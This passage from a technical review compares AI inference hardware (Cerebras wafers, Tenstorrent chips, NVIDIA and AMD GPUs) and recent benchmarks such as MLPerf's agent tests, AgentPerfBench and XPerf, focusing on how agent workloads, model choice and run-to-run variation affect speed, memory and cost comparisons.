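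NVIDIA and AMD put stacks of fast memory beside the processor. These hold a lot of data, but agents can still fill them. Zhao and Liu report that a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens, and its key-value cache would take 98 gigabytes on Llama 3 70B. An operator can add GPUs to hold more caches, but the GPUs' arithmetic units will still be mostly idle during decode.

### Cerebras: a wafer with its memory on the chip

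Chip factories normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as one processor, the WSE-3, with 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them. The complete machine is called the CS-3. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, written for SemiAnalysis, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) calculate that the wafer can do 0.74 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, compared with 295 for an H100. At that ratio, even a decode step for one user could in theory keep the wafer's arithmetic units busy.

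The Cerebras wafer's weak point is its external connection, which carries 150 gigabytes a second. An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU can exchange data with neighbouring GPUs six times as fast. Cerebras therefore divides a large model by layers, so that only small intermediate results pass between wafers. Llama 3 70B takes four wafers, and keeping them all busy requires at least four batches in progress, each at a different stage.

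That arrangement leaves little memory for agents. Four wafers hold 176 gigabytes, and storing the weights at 16 bits leaves 36 gigabytes for caches. If four sessions share that space equally, each can cache at most about 27,000 tokens.

Cerebras can move caches to a server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory. The cache of a 100,000-token session would be split across the four wafers, with about 8 gigabytes on each, and would take about 55 milliseconds to load at the full rate. At 2,000 tokens a second, the system could generate 110 tokens in that time. The median call in the coding sessions that Lau and colleagues analysed generated 32, so loading the cache could take longer than generating the answer.

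In May 2026, the longest context on Cerebras's public service was 128,000 tokens, and almost half of the coding-agent requests that Xie and colleagues had collected were longer. They estimate that 24 CS-3s cost about as much as five GB300 NVL72 racks, but the racks would have about 100 terabytes of fast memory and the CS-3s about one. Newer models such as DeepSeek V4 compress their caches heavily, which Xie and colleagues think could make Cerebras attractive even for models with more than a trillion parameters, given enough simultaneous users.

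### Tenstorrent: a grid of small cores

Tenstorrent's Blackhole has 120 cores in a grid and 32 gigabytes of main memory. Each core has 1.5 megabytes of its own memory, units for matrix and vector arithmetic, and five small processors that direct the work. Two networks on the chip carry data between the cores and to main memory. The cores share no cache, so software has to plan every transfer.

The matrix units work on tiles of 32 by 32 numbers. During decode, each session contributes one row, so a single session leaves 31 of the 32 rows as padding. Batching fills those rows with more sessions, which makes it especially useful on this chip. The same padding could waste memory in the KV cache, but Moritz and Dong avoid this by storing each key and value side by side in one row.

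Long contexts require many chips, and Tenstorrent connects its chips with Ethernet. A server with 32 of its Blackhole chips has about a terabyte of memory and 16 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Two B200s have the same bandwidth but only 384 gigabytes of memory. Judging by these specifications, the Tenstorrent server suits an operator who runs many long sessions and can accept slow answers, provided the software can keep all 32 chips working together.

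### A comparison of eight platforms

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It compares NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X with the Cerebras CS-3, SambaNova's SN40, Groq's chip, Google's TPU v5e and Intel's first-generation Gaudi. It doesn't include Tenstorrent.

Their main finding is that the best platform changes with batch size, sequence length and model size. For Llama 3.1 70B with a 128,000-token context, Cerebras had the best combination of speed and energy per token in small batches. As batches grew, SambaNova, MI300X, H100 and TPU systems became better choices. On the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the H100 and MI300X were competitive with Cerebras even for a single request.

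These results come from a model of the hardware, because the researchers couldn't vary batch size in the same way on every machine. They include the time chips spend communicating with each other. Groq's chips hold only 230 megabytes each, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs hundreds of them. Groq was among the best systems for decode when the researchers ignored communication time, but not when they included it.

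On Llama 3.1 8B with small batches, the CS-3's measured time per token was 23% of the H100's, making it about 4.4 times as fast. Its memory bandwidth is roughly 6,300 times as high, so bandwidth stops being the limit long before the wafer reaches its peak bandwidth. Delays in passing results through the layers are a likely reason.

This measurement is also hard to reconcile with Cerebras's own figures. EPCC's *Largest Cerebras CS-3 cluster in Europe installed at the University of Edinburgh* (2025) repeats the company's claim of more than 2,000 tokens a second on popular models, "up to 70x faster than leading GPU solutions". At 16 bits, an H100 can generate at most about 209 tokens a second for one user of an 8-billion-parameter model, so a system 4.4 times as fast would generate no more than about 900. The software on the researchers' machine may be slower than the software Cerebras uses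 for its cloud service, which would matter to anyone buying the machine.

Peak specifications also skewed a comparison of power use. Golden and colleagues calculate that a CS-3 uses 0.54 times as much power as H100s with the same total arithmetic capacity. They use Cerebras's figure of 125,000 trillion operations a second. Xie and colleagues explain that this figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations. The H100 figure assumes it can skip half. Without skipping, the CS-3's capacity relative to the H100s falls by a factor of four, so it would need about 2.2 times as much power as H100s with the same capacity. The modelled results for prefill also depend on peak arithmetic, so they may favour Cerebras for the same reason.

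The power measurements are more useful for agents. When idle, the NVIDIA and AMD GPUs drew 20% of their rated power, SambaNova's system 40% and the CS-3 80%. The CS-3 matched the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s when it was busy 34% of the time. Below that level, the GPUs would presumably use less energy. Companies' internal developer tools typically keep GPUs busy only 15% to 22% of the time. The CS-3 would also be a poor match for a lone agent that often waits for tools, because it would draw most of its rated power during those waits.

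Golden and colleagues report that moving a byte 161 millimetres across the wafer takes about 1/34,000 as much energy as sending it between H100s. The formula in their paper divides power by time, although energy is power multiplied by time. This could be a printing error, but the exact ratio is unsafe to use until someone confirms the calculation. Moving data within one piece of silicon should still take far less energy than moving it between chips.

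In *DABench-LLM*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied dataflow accelerators, on which each calculation starts as soon as its inputs arrive. They tested chips from SambaNova and Graphcore along with Cerebras's older WSE-2, which they chose because chip-level data for the newer CS-3 weren't public. Using parts of GPT-2 and Llama 2, they measured how much of a chip the work occupies and how evenly the work is spread, because the slowest part usually limits the whole. This helps developers find bottlenecks, but the tests covered training, so they can't show how fast an agent would run.

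### New tests of Tenstorrent systems

In February 2026, the benchmarking site Haimaker published *Tenstorrent Wormhole (32x)* (2026), a test of 32 chips from the generation before Blackhole. They ran Llama 3.3 70B with up to 512 requests at once. With 128 input and 512 output tokens, the results were:

| Requests at once | Average TTFT | Speed for each user after the first token | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
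| 1 | 0.2 s | 63 tokens/s | 61 tokens/s |
| 8 | 1.4 s | 62 tokens/s | 386 tokens/s |
| 32 | 5.6 s | 59 tokens/s | 1,091 tokens/s |
| 64 | 9.4 s | 60 tokens/s | 949 tokens/s |

The speeds in the third column are estimates from the published response times. They hardly change between one user and 32, so the system handled decode well. The problem was the wait before decode, because each extra request added about 0.175 seconds to everyone's TTFT. This suggests that the system read the prompts one after another and started decoding only after reading them all. Throughput stopped growing after 32 requests, probably because the system served no more than 32 at a time.

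Agents would make this worse because their prompts are longer. With 2,048-token prompts, the system processed about 6,000 tokens a second. If 32 agents started together with 10,000 new tokens each, they would wait about 54 seconds at that rate. Staggered starts and cached prompts would help, but the test doesn't show by how much.

Tenstorrent's own figure for this class of machine is much higher, at 4,000 to 5,000 tokens a second on Llama 70B with 32 users, according to *Inside the Tenstorrent Chips*, a blog post from a company that rents out GPUs. Haimaker's result is about a quarter of that, and leaving out the wait for the first token would raise it only to about 1,900. Tenstorrent may have used better software or a more compact number format, and a buyer would need to know which.

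Moritz and Dong tested newer Blackhole chips in November with libtt, their own software for running existing AI programs on Tenstorrent hardware. Qwen3-8B generated 47 tokens a second on one chip and 124 on four. With 16 requests at once, four chips produced 1,139 tokens a second in total.

They also ran the same serving program on one Blackhole and one Google TPU v6e. The TPU has 3.2 times the bandwidth, and it was 2.8 to 3.2 times as fast for a single request. With 16 requests, the gap was similar on two of the three models, but the TPU was 5.7 times as fast on Qwen3.5-9B. Blackhole therefore uses its bandwidth about as well as the TPU when decoding for one user, but not always for several. The longest prompt in these tests had 215 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about performance on agent tasks.

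### Why unlike chips are hard to compare

Software can change a result as much as a new chip would. Fixstars' *Optimizing gpt-oss-120b Inference on the Tenstorrent TT-QuietBox* reports a 45.7% increase in decode speed from software changes alone. Moritz and Dong, who had made nearly 400 patches to Tenstorrent's code, ran Qwen3.5-9B on one Blackhole at 43 tokens a second with their software, compared with 22 for Tenstorrent's own. The first results of a port can be especially misleading. *Exploring spectral element methods on the Tenstorrent RISC-V accelerator* (2026) reports that a scientific program moved to a Wormhole card initially ran slower than on a single CPU core.

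Golden and colleagues found that software had less effect on the systems they tested. Groq's speed didn't change significantly over six months and 13 versions of its software. They concluded that hardware explains most of the differences between platforms, although turning off optimisations on the H100 increased time per token by up to 2.14 times. Their conclusion may hold for mature software, but the tests on Tenstorrent's chips suggest that it doesn't apply to them yet.

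Finding a model that runs on every chip is also hard. Golden and colleagues took about a year and a half to get Llama running on nine Groq racks, and even then they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. The team could run Llama 3.1 8B on their CS-3 but had to use Cerebras's online service for the 70B version. In May 2026, the largest model in full production on that service had 120 billion parameters. The choice of model also affects the result, because a model small enough for one wafer avoids Cerebras's slow outside links, which a very large model depends on for every token.

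The list of supported models changes quickly. Patel and Singh found that much of Tenstorrent's verified support in early 2026 was for the older Wormhole cards. Tenstorrent has since added a more recent model, according to *MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Now Live on Tenstorrent*, an announcement on the industry site Design & Reuse. The company also has more money to spend on software after raising $1.5 billion in October, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B*.

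Online services provide access to scarce hardware but limit what a benchmark can measure. Golden and colleagues had to use them for the SN40 and for Groq's language-model results. A tester using such a service can measure response times, but these include network delays and possibly time in a queue. The tester can't measure power and may not know how many chips handled the request. Even with direct access, power readings may be too infrequent. Across the machines in the study, the interval ranged from a millisecond to 10 minutes, and a reading every 10 minutes can't show what a chip draws during a one-second tool wait.

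The price of a CS-3 may be the hardest figure to find for TEAS's rent-and-buy model. Xie and colleagues estimate that building one, with its memory server, costs about $450,000. They also suggest comparing a wafer with about $1 million of other hardware. Spread over four years, the first figure comes to $12.84 an hour and the second to $28.54. If TEAS used the higher figure and found Cerebras 50% more expensive per task than a GPU, switching to the lower one could make Cerebras cheaper. GPU prices are better known but also vary. Patel and Singh give $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100 and $15,000 to $20,000 for an MI300X.

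### EPCC's test systems

EPCC bought a Cerebras CS-1 in 2021, replaced it with a CS-2 in 2022 and added a second CS-2 in December 2023, according to Johnson (2024), in *Faster large language model training with a Cerebras CS-2 Wafer-Scale Cluster*. Its cluster of four CS-3s entered service in April 2025. *Edinburgh International Data Facility*, EPCC's description of its data service, lists the four CS-3s along with servers that use NVIDIA's A100, H100 and H200. It lists no AMD GPUs or Tenstorrent systems, so the TEAS team may have tested those elsewhere.

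EPCC doesn't say whether TEAS used its CS-3s. If TEAS did, the machines' memory would limit the choice of model. Llama 3 70B would fit at 16 bits and leave the same 36 gigabytes for caches. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis have both used, would need about 800 gigabytes for its weights even at 4 bits, more than four times what the cluster holds. The TEAS team would have to run a smaller model there or use Cerebras's cloud.

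The choice of software could also affect the result. University researchers developed their own inference software for language models on the earlier CS-2s, so the team could have run either that software or Cerebras's.

### ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab

The Scaling Inference Lab, run by the non-profit company CommonAI, builds racks around unproven hardware so that people can run AI models on it. The lab has £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from the UK government. ARIA plans a new experimental rack every six months.

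Each rack contains only one unproven technology, which could be a chip, a type of memory or a network, so the cause of a failure is easier to find. But comparing the rack with a commercial system doesn't fully isolate the effect of the new part, because the two systems may differ in many other ways.

ARIA lists four projects, which it calls clusters:

| Cluster | Partner | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
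| 1 | Quettaflop AI | Dividing a model by layers across cheap or older GPUs |
| 2 | Callosum | Giving different parts of the work to different kinds of chip |
| 3 | Oriole Networks | Fast optical switches between chips |
| 4 | Lumai | Computing with light |

The first uses the method Cerebras uses to spread a model across wafers. It needs little bandwidth between chips, which makes cheap networks practical, but it needs several batches in progress to keep every chip busy. Older GPUs might therefore not have enough memory for all the caches in long agent sessions. The second could address the different demands of prefill and decode, which Zhao and Liu expect will lead to separate chips for each.

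AMD and Tenstorrent have publicly supported the Lab, and Tenstorrent says it is working with ARIA on an open rack design. ARIA intends to run real workloads on the racks and compare them with commercial systems. TEAS would be an obvious candidate for that comparison, but ARIA hasn't said that the Lab uses it.

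## September to December 2026: MLPerf's agent tests and new measurements of agent workloads

The first MLPerf Inference results for an AI agent appeared on 16 September 2026, two weeks after TEAS. They covered small machines, and agent results for a data-centre rack followed in November. Two research groups also measured how agents load a GPU and how much their behaviour changes from run to run. Their measurements show how strongly the choice of model and the number of repeat runs can affect results like those in TEAS.

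### MLPerf's agent tests

MLPerf Inference is the part of MLPerf that measures how fast trained models run. It is open-source and peer-reviewed, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). Each test fixes a model, a dataset and an accuracy target, and companies submit results from systems they tuned themselves. Version 6.1, the September round, had a record 30 submitters, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

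The round added two tests that go beyond putting one question to one model. The first runs a coding agent on an edge machine, a small computer outside the data centre, and tests accuracy and speed separately. Daws (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* that Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, cut the running time of these multi-turn sessions 6.4-fold. The second test times a chain of models that searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Like TEAS, it times a whole pipeline, but the steps are fixed rather than chosen by an agent.

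To judge which system did more work for the money, a buyer needs prices as well as the speeds in the main data-centre results. Digital Matters points out that the MLCommons release gave no cost, price or energy figures. A cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips came first on DeepSeek-R1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), while NVIDIA entered GB300 and GB200 systems with 288 GPUs. With that many more chips, AMD's cluster would have won even if each chip had been only 57% as fast as NVIDIA's. On gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, GB300 led among systems with 8 and 72 GPUs. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Mathews, 2026) lists recommendation, text and video models among AMD's workloads, but no agents.

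MLCommons put its larger agent test in a separate framework, MLPerf Endpoints. MLCommons (2026) introduced it in March with results from nearly a dozen systems. MLPerf Endpoints accepts submissions at any time and sends requests through an interface like OpenAI's, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. A chip maker therefore needs a server that answers standard requests, which should make it easier for companies with unusual hardware to take part.

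MLPerf's agent test dates from July, before TEAS. *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) describes more than 900 recorded sessions with over 30,000 turns, or about 33 turns each. The models are Kimi K2.6 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with contexts of up to 262,000 tokens. The test plots total throughput against the progress each user makes. Accuracy checks at three levels prevent a system from improving its result by cutting its answers short.

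Half of the design comes from coding and half from office work. The coding sessions have long contexts that keep growing. In the office sessions, an agent resolves a customer's case in relatively few turns, but every session opens with the same large block of tool descriptions, business rules and policies. Workato, which sells business automation software, built the office half from its knowledge of real workflows and used simulated customer data.

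The office sessions test how well a group of servers shares its caches, which a single coding session can't test. Suppose 50 companies each have a standard prompt of 20,000 tokens, and eight servers handle their conversations. If each company's conversations always go to the same server, the servers store each prompt once, or 1 million tokens in total. If conversations go to servers at random, every server eventually stores all 50 prompts, or 8 million tokens in total. On Llama 3 70B, the caches would take up about 330 gigabytes in the first case and 2.6 terabytes in the second.

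Chip makers had a large part in building the test. Engineers from NVIDIA and Intel chaired the group, and AMD engineers contributed. NVIDIA also supplied the coding sessions and the small model that guesses tokens for Kimi K2.6 in speculative decoding. A workload from NVIDIA could favour its chips, although its rivals were in the group and anyone can examine the sessions under an open licence.

### Why one new chip can look 2, 10 or 30 times better

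On 16 November, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack led on agent performance in version 1.0 of MLPerf Endpoints. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), also from NVIDIA, reports a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt over the previous generation.

Other tests give very different figures for what is probably the same step between generations. In MLPerf Inference v6.1, Vera Rubin was 95% faster than GB300. On AgentX, NVIDIA claimed up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens a second per user. Only two of the three measures divide by power, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

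Part of the explanation may be the speed at which each comparison takes place. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a chip serving several users, that fetching data is the only thing that takes time during decode. Call the older chip's top speed for one user, before it has to read any cache, its limit. If a buyer wants a fraction *f* of that limit and the newer chip has *g* times the bandwidth, then with the same model and caches on both,

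$$\text{gain in throughput} = \frac{g - f}{1 - f}$$

For a newer chip with twice the bandwidth, the gain is:

| Speed the buyer wants, as a share of the older chip's limit | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 3 times |
| 90% | 11 times |
| 97% | 34 times |

Near its limit, the older chip spends almost all its time fetching weights and can serve hardly any users, so even a modest improvement looks enormous. The formula ignores memory capacity and prefill, and it doesn't reproduce NVIDIA's tests. But it shows how a twofold and a thirtyfold gain could both be accurate for the same pair of chips. Someone who wants cheap answers and can accept slow ones would get the twofold gain.

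### What MLPerf leaves for TEAS to do

EPCC was right to criticize most hardware benchmarks in 2026 for using fixed-length requests, but AA-AgentPerf, AgentX and MLPerf's agent test already used long sessions with growing contexts by the time TEAS was released. MLPerf also has the advantage that several competing companies already accept its rules.

The remaining gap is narrower and has more to do with cost and choice of hardware. MLPerf has no equivalent of TEAS's model for comparing renting hardware with buying it. Its submissions are voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay out, whereas a research team can test that company's chips itself if it can get access to them. If the TEAS team publishes comparable results for Tenstorrent and Cerebras, along with the prices behind them, buyers will have information that MLPerf doesn't promise to provide.

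### AgentPerfBench: raising the load until throughput stops growing

AgentPerfBench, which came out in September, is the work of researchers at Imperial College London, Cambridge and Oxford. One of them, Robert Mullins, also co-leads ARIA's simulation project, but AgentPerfBench is separate from TEAS. Lau and colleagues built five main workload profiles from existing collections of chats and agent sessions:

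| Profile | Source | Median input per request | Median output per request | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chat question | ShareGPT | 187 tokens | 299 tokens | 1 |
| Chat session | ShareGPT | 1,291 | 169 | 10 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench | 9,995 | 32 | 85 |
| Terminal agent | Terminal-Bench | 7,811 | 31 | 61 |
| Computer-use agent | OSWorld | 1,399 | 85 | 8 |

ShareGPT is a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer. The computer-use agent's requests are closer in length to those in a chat session than to those from a coding agent, so agent workloads can differ quite a lot from one another.

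The test keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finishes. It then raises that number until the rate at which the system completes requests stops increasing, a point called saturation. A test at a single load can't show whether a system has reached that point. The researchers ran models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters on NVIDIA's H100 and A100 data-centre GPUs and its RTX 3090 and RTX 2080 Ti desktop GPUs.

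On Llama 3.1 70B with H100s, moving from chat to coding agents raised TTFT at saturation from 239 to 1,139 milliseconds and TPOT from 19 to 28. The wait for the first token therefore grew much more than the gap between later ones. Tests of other models on H100s showed how much the choice of model matters:

| Model | TTFT, chat | TTFT, coding agent | Requests per second, chat | Requests per second, coding agent |
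|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 s | 11.7 s | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0 s | 7.0 s | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, two GPUs | 1.5 s | 2.7 s | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.3 s | 2.2 s | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, two GPUs | 0.2 s | 2.1 s | 11.0 | 13.6 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, an H100 completed 5.6 times as many chat requests per second as coding requests. With gpt-oss-20b, it completed slightly more coding requests than chat requests. A coding request needs far fewer output tokens, so it is less work for the server if the server can handle the long prompt. gpt-oss-20b probably handles long prompts better because it uses only 4 of its 32 experts for each token and needs a much smaller cache. Lau and colleagues calculate that with Llama, the coding agents' caches no longer fit on one H100 by the time 40 requests are in progress. This is consistent with a rough estimate of around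 45 requests in progress at saturation, based on 2.4 requests a second at about 19 seconds each.

A benchmark that used only Llama 3.1 8B would therefore make agents look far harder to serve than one that used only gpt-oss-20b, and it would favour chips with more memory. EPCC doesn't name the models TEAS uses, so readers can't yet tell how its choice of models affects the results.

The choice of unit changes the picture as well. Multiplying the request rates for Llama 3.1 8B by the median lengths of the sessions in this test gives rough totals:

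| Measure | Chat | Coding agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 13.5 | 2.4 | 5.6 times lower |
| Output tokens per second | 3,320 | 77 | 43 times lower |
| Input tokens per second, including cached ones | 11,300 | 17,500 | 1.5 times higher |

Depending on the metric, the same chip running the same sessions looks 43 times worse at agents or somewhat better. Requests per second is the most sensible of the three metrics here, but it counts a request to list some files the same as a request for a long edit. Cost per task, which TEAS could report from its session times, would avoid that problem.

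### Where the evidence on overload is weaker

Agent throughput levels off at a lower load than chat throughput, but it usually doesn't collapse. Lau and colleagues compared 66 agent configurations at 200 and 320 requests in progress. At the higher load, throughput stayed within 10% of its earlier level in 41 configurations and fell by more than 10% in 15, while chat gained a median of 11%. They conclude that agents lose 43% to 76% of their throughput over this range while chat continues to gain, but those percentages come from four selected examples.

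One of the chat examples also looks faulty. On a single H100, Llama 3.1 8B went from 9.6 to 31.2 requests a second as the number of requests in progress rose from 200 to 320. Dividing requests in progress by requests finished per second gives about 21 seconds per request at the lower load and 10 at the higher. A busier server shouldn't finish each request in half the time, so something other than the load probably changed between the runs.

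The researchers also suggest that agents shift the limit from memory bandwidth to arithmetic. On an H100, arithmetic becomes the limit above 295 operations per byte fetched. By their measure, a coding agent reaches 2,409 and chat reaches 181, which would weaken the case for hardware designed mainly for fast decode. But their breakdown by phase treats all 12,929 tokens of the coding agent's prompt as new. If the cache covers 95% of the prompt, about 650 tokens remain, and the formula for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gives about 490 operations per byte, which is still above 295 but much closer to it. A turn that adds fewer than about 345 tokens would fall below 295 unless the server processed it together with others. Which kind of chip suits agents therefore depends partly on how well the server keeps its cache.

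The tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine and cut off contexts at 32,000 tokens or less. AgentX's median request is more than four times that length. AgentPerfBench doesn't cover the newest NVIDIA chips or any from other companies, so its results can't be used to check TEAS's comparisons of those chips.

Lau and colleagues also write that no public benchmark measured agents that use tools over many turns. That was out of date by September, because Artificial Analysis had published results from replayed coding sessions in June, and Quilici and colleagues had released AgentX under an open licence in August. The AgentPerfBench paper compares its benchmark with MLPerf, InferenceX and several other tools, but not with TEAS, which came out in the same month.

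### Whether a speed test needs real prompts

Recorded prompts are hard to share because they can contain private code, and long sessions take a lot of computing to replay in full. AgentPerfBench therefore also offers synthetic sessions, which use made-up text but have lengths and turn counts drawn from the real sessions. Lau and colleagues tested how closely the synthetic sessions matched the real ones by comparing the total time for each request.

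Their first version used text that resembled code but gave every session a different opening. Its times were off by 21.6% on average, and by 31.1% in turns 10 to 19. Turning off the server's cache in both tests reduced these errors to 9.3% and 11.7%, which suggested that caching was the main cause. Real coding agents all begin with the same instructions, so the server can process them once and reuse the result across sessions. When the researchers gave every synthetic session the same first 1,024 tokens, the errors fell to 2.4% and 3.2%.

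This result is useful to anyone who wants a cheap speed test. It also supports the approach of AgentX, whose published data preserve which text repeats without revealing the text itself. But the check used one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one H100 with five requests in progress. It didn't cover saturation, when around 45 requests would be in progress and the server would have to remove some sessions' caches to make room for others. Small differences in which text repeats could matter much more then.

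Llama 3.1 8B also uses all its weights for every token, and the content of a prompt matters least for this kind of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which experts the chip has to fetch, so made-up text might use more or fewer experts than real code. Made-up text can also distort the speed of speculative decoding, as it can in AgentX.

For TEAS, synthetic prompts could replace real ones in speed tests of a model without experts, if the team confirmed that the speeds match under heavy load. They can't replace real tasks in the accuracy check, because they have no right answers. A sensible compromise would be to run real tasks once on every configuration to check the answers, and use synthetic sessions for the many repeat runs that precise timing needs.

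### XPerf: how much identical runs differ

Tests with XPerf, a tool from the University of Illinois and IBM Research, show why those repeat runs matter. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a simple coding agent twice on the same SWE-bench problems, with the same model (gpt-oss-120b), arrival times and random seed. The number of model calls for the same problem still differed between the two runs by an average of 12.9, about three-quarters of the average number per problem.

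Rounding differences can cause this even on the same hardware, because the mix of requests in a batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Software that gives a request the same result whatever batch it is in can remove this source of variation, but it is usually much slower.

The differences didn't cancel out over a large number of problems. Over two hours, with 4.5 new problems a minute, the second run's average completion time was 25% lower than the first's, and its requests spent 65% less time in queues, even though the hardware and software were the same. If the runs had been on different chips, a reader would have concluded that one chip was a third faster than the other.

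About 540 problems arrive in two hours at that rate, which would be a comfortable sample if each took its time independently of the others. But sessions on a shared server affect one another, because a few long ones delay everyone behind them. The simplest model of a queue shows how strong this effect can be. If a request takes time *S* on an otherwise empty server, and the server is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average response time is

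$$\text{response time} = \frac{S}{1 - u}$$

Adding 2% more work per request increases the average response time by 4% on a server that is busy half the time, and by 24% on one that is busy 90% of the time. The figures would differ for real serving software, which handles many requests at once, but a small increase in work still causes a much larger increase in response time as a server fills up.

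TEAS's roadmap includes adding more samples for each configuration. If the team runs live agents on a busy system, it should repeat whole runs as well as add tasks to each one. Ten runs of 50 tasks would show how much the average varies by chance between runs, which one run of 500 tasks can't show.

XPerf's own solution is a more exact form of trace replay. It records every model call and tool call in a live run, works out which calls had to wait for which, and repeats them in that order with the recorded tool times. It sends the original input tokens and can force the server to produce the original output tokens. Each prompt contains the agent's earlier answers, so forcing the same answers should let the server reuse its cache for that text, as it would in a live session. Total replay times were within 3% of the originals on average, in tests with single requests and with several at once.

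XPerf covers eight applications, including coding, research assistants and question answering. This variety is useful because some agents make one call after another, while others start many calls at once to summarise search results. Wang and colleagues also used the tool to find prompts that prevented caching, as well as servers where sessions kept pushing out one another's caches.

Exact replay would be harder across the chips TEAS covers. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so testers can't simply replay one model's recording on another. Forcing a model to produce the recorded output also requires control over the serving software, which testers are unlikely to have when they use a company's online service. Cerebras's online service may be the only practical way to test its larger models.

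### How much of an agent's time goes to tools

No single percentage describes the share of time that agents spend on tools, because the model's share depends on how busy the chip is. Lau and colleagues' medians make it possible to estimate a range. The table uses coding calls with 32 output tokens and adds the median waits from AA-AgentPerf, about 1 second, and AgentX, 3.84 seconds:

| Measurement | Time per model call | Tool share with 1 s waits | Tool share with 3.84 s waits |
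|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, saturated | 18.8 s | 5% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b on two H100s, saturated | 2.9 s | 26% | 57% |
| Separate test of 88-turn sessions | 1.0 s | 51% | 80% |

These figures are rough, since they combine medians from different sources and some of AgentX's waits were for people. But the range is so wide that a claim such as "tools take half the time" means little without the model, the hardware and the load. On the same server, tools could take very little of a session when the server is saturated and most of it when only one agent is running.

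Tools' share of the time also rises as chips get faster. If a system such as the CS-3 cut a model call to 0.3 seconds, a one-second tool call would take up 77% of the time, and an even faster chip would hardly make a noticeable difference. TEAS times compute and tools separately, which is therefore most useful for the fastest hardware it covers. On a slow or overloaded chip, the separate timings would mainly confirm that the chip is the problem.

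For an operator who cares about throughput, tool waits matter because of the memory they tie up. AgentPerfBench leaves this out, since it sends the next turn as soon as the last answer is complete. With real tools, an operator needs more open sessions to keep the chip equally busy:

$$\text{open sessions} = \text{calls in progress} \times \frac{\text{call time} + \text{tool wait}}{\text{call time}}$$

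With calls of 2.9 seconds and waits of 3.84 seconds, keeping 40 calls in progress takes more than 90 open sessions. The server has to store or move the caches of the over 50 sessions that aren't using the chip. For this reason, AgentPerfBench probably understates the pressure agents put on memory.

Those same sessions all run tools at once. If each tool kept one processor core busy, the two GPUs in this example would need more than 50 cores beside them, and a server with eight GPUs would need more than 200. Compiling code and running tests can use a core fully, whereas a web search mostly waits for another computer. Roach's test of processors without a GPU is most useful for work like compiling and testing, where too few cores would lengthen every wait for a tool and leave the GPUs with too few requests. A TEAS run with one session at a time would not reveal the shortage of cores, so the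 number of sessions in each test matters as much for the processor as for the chip.
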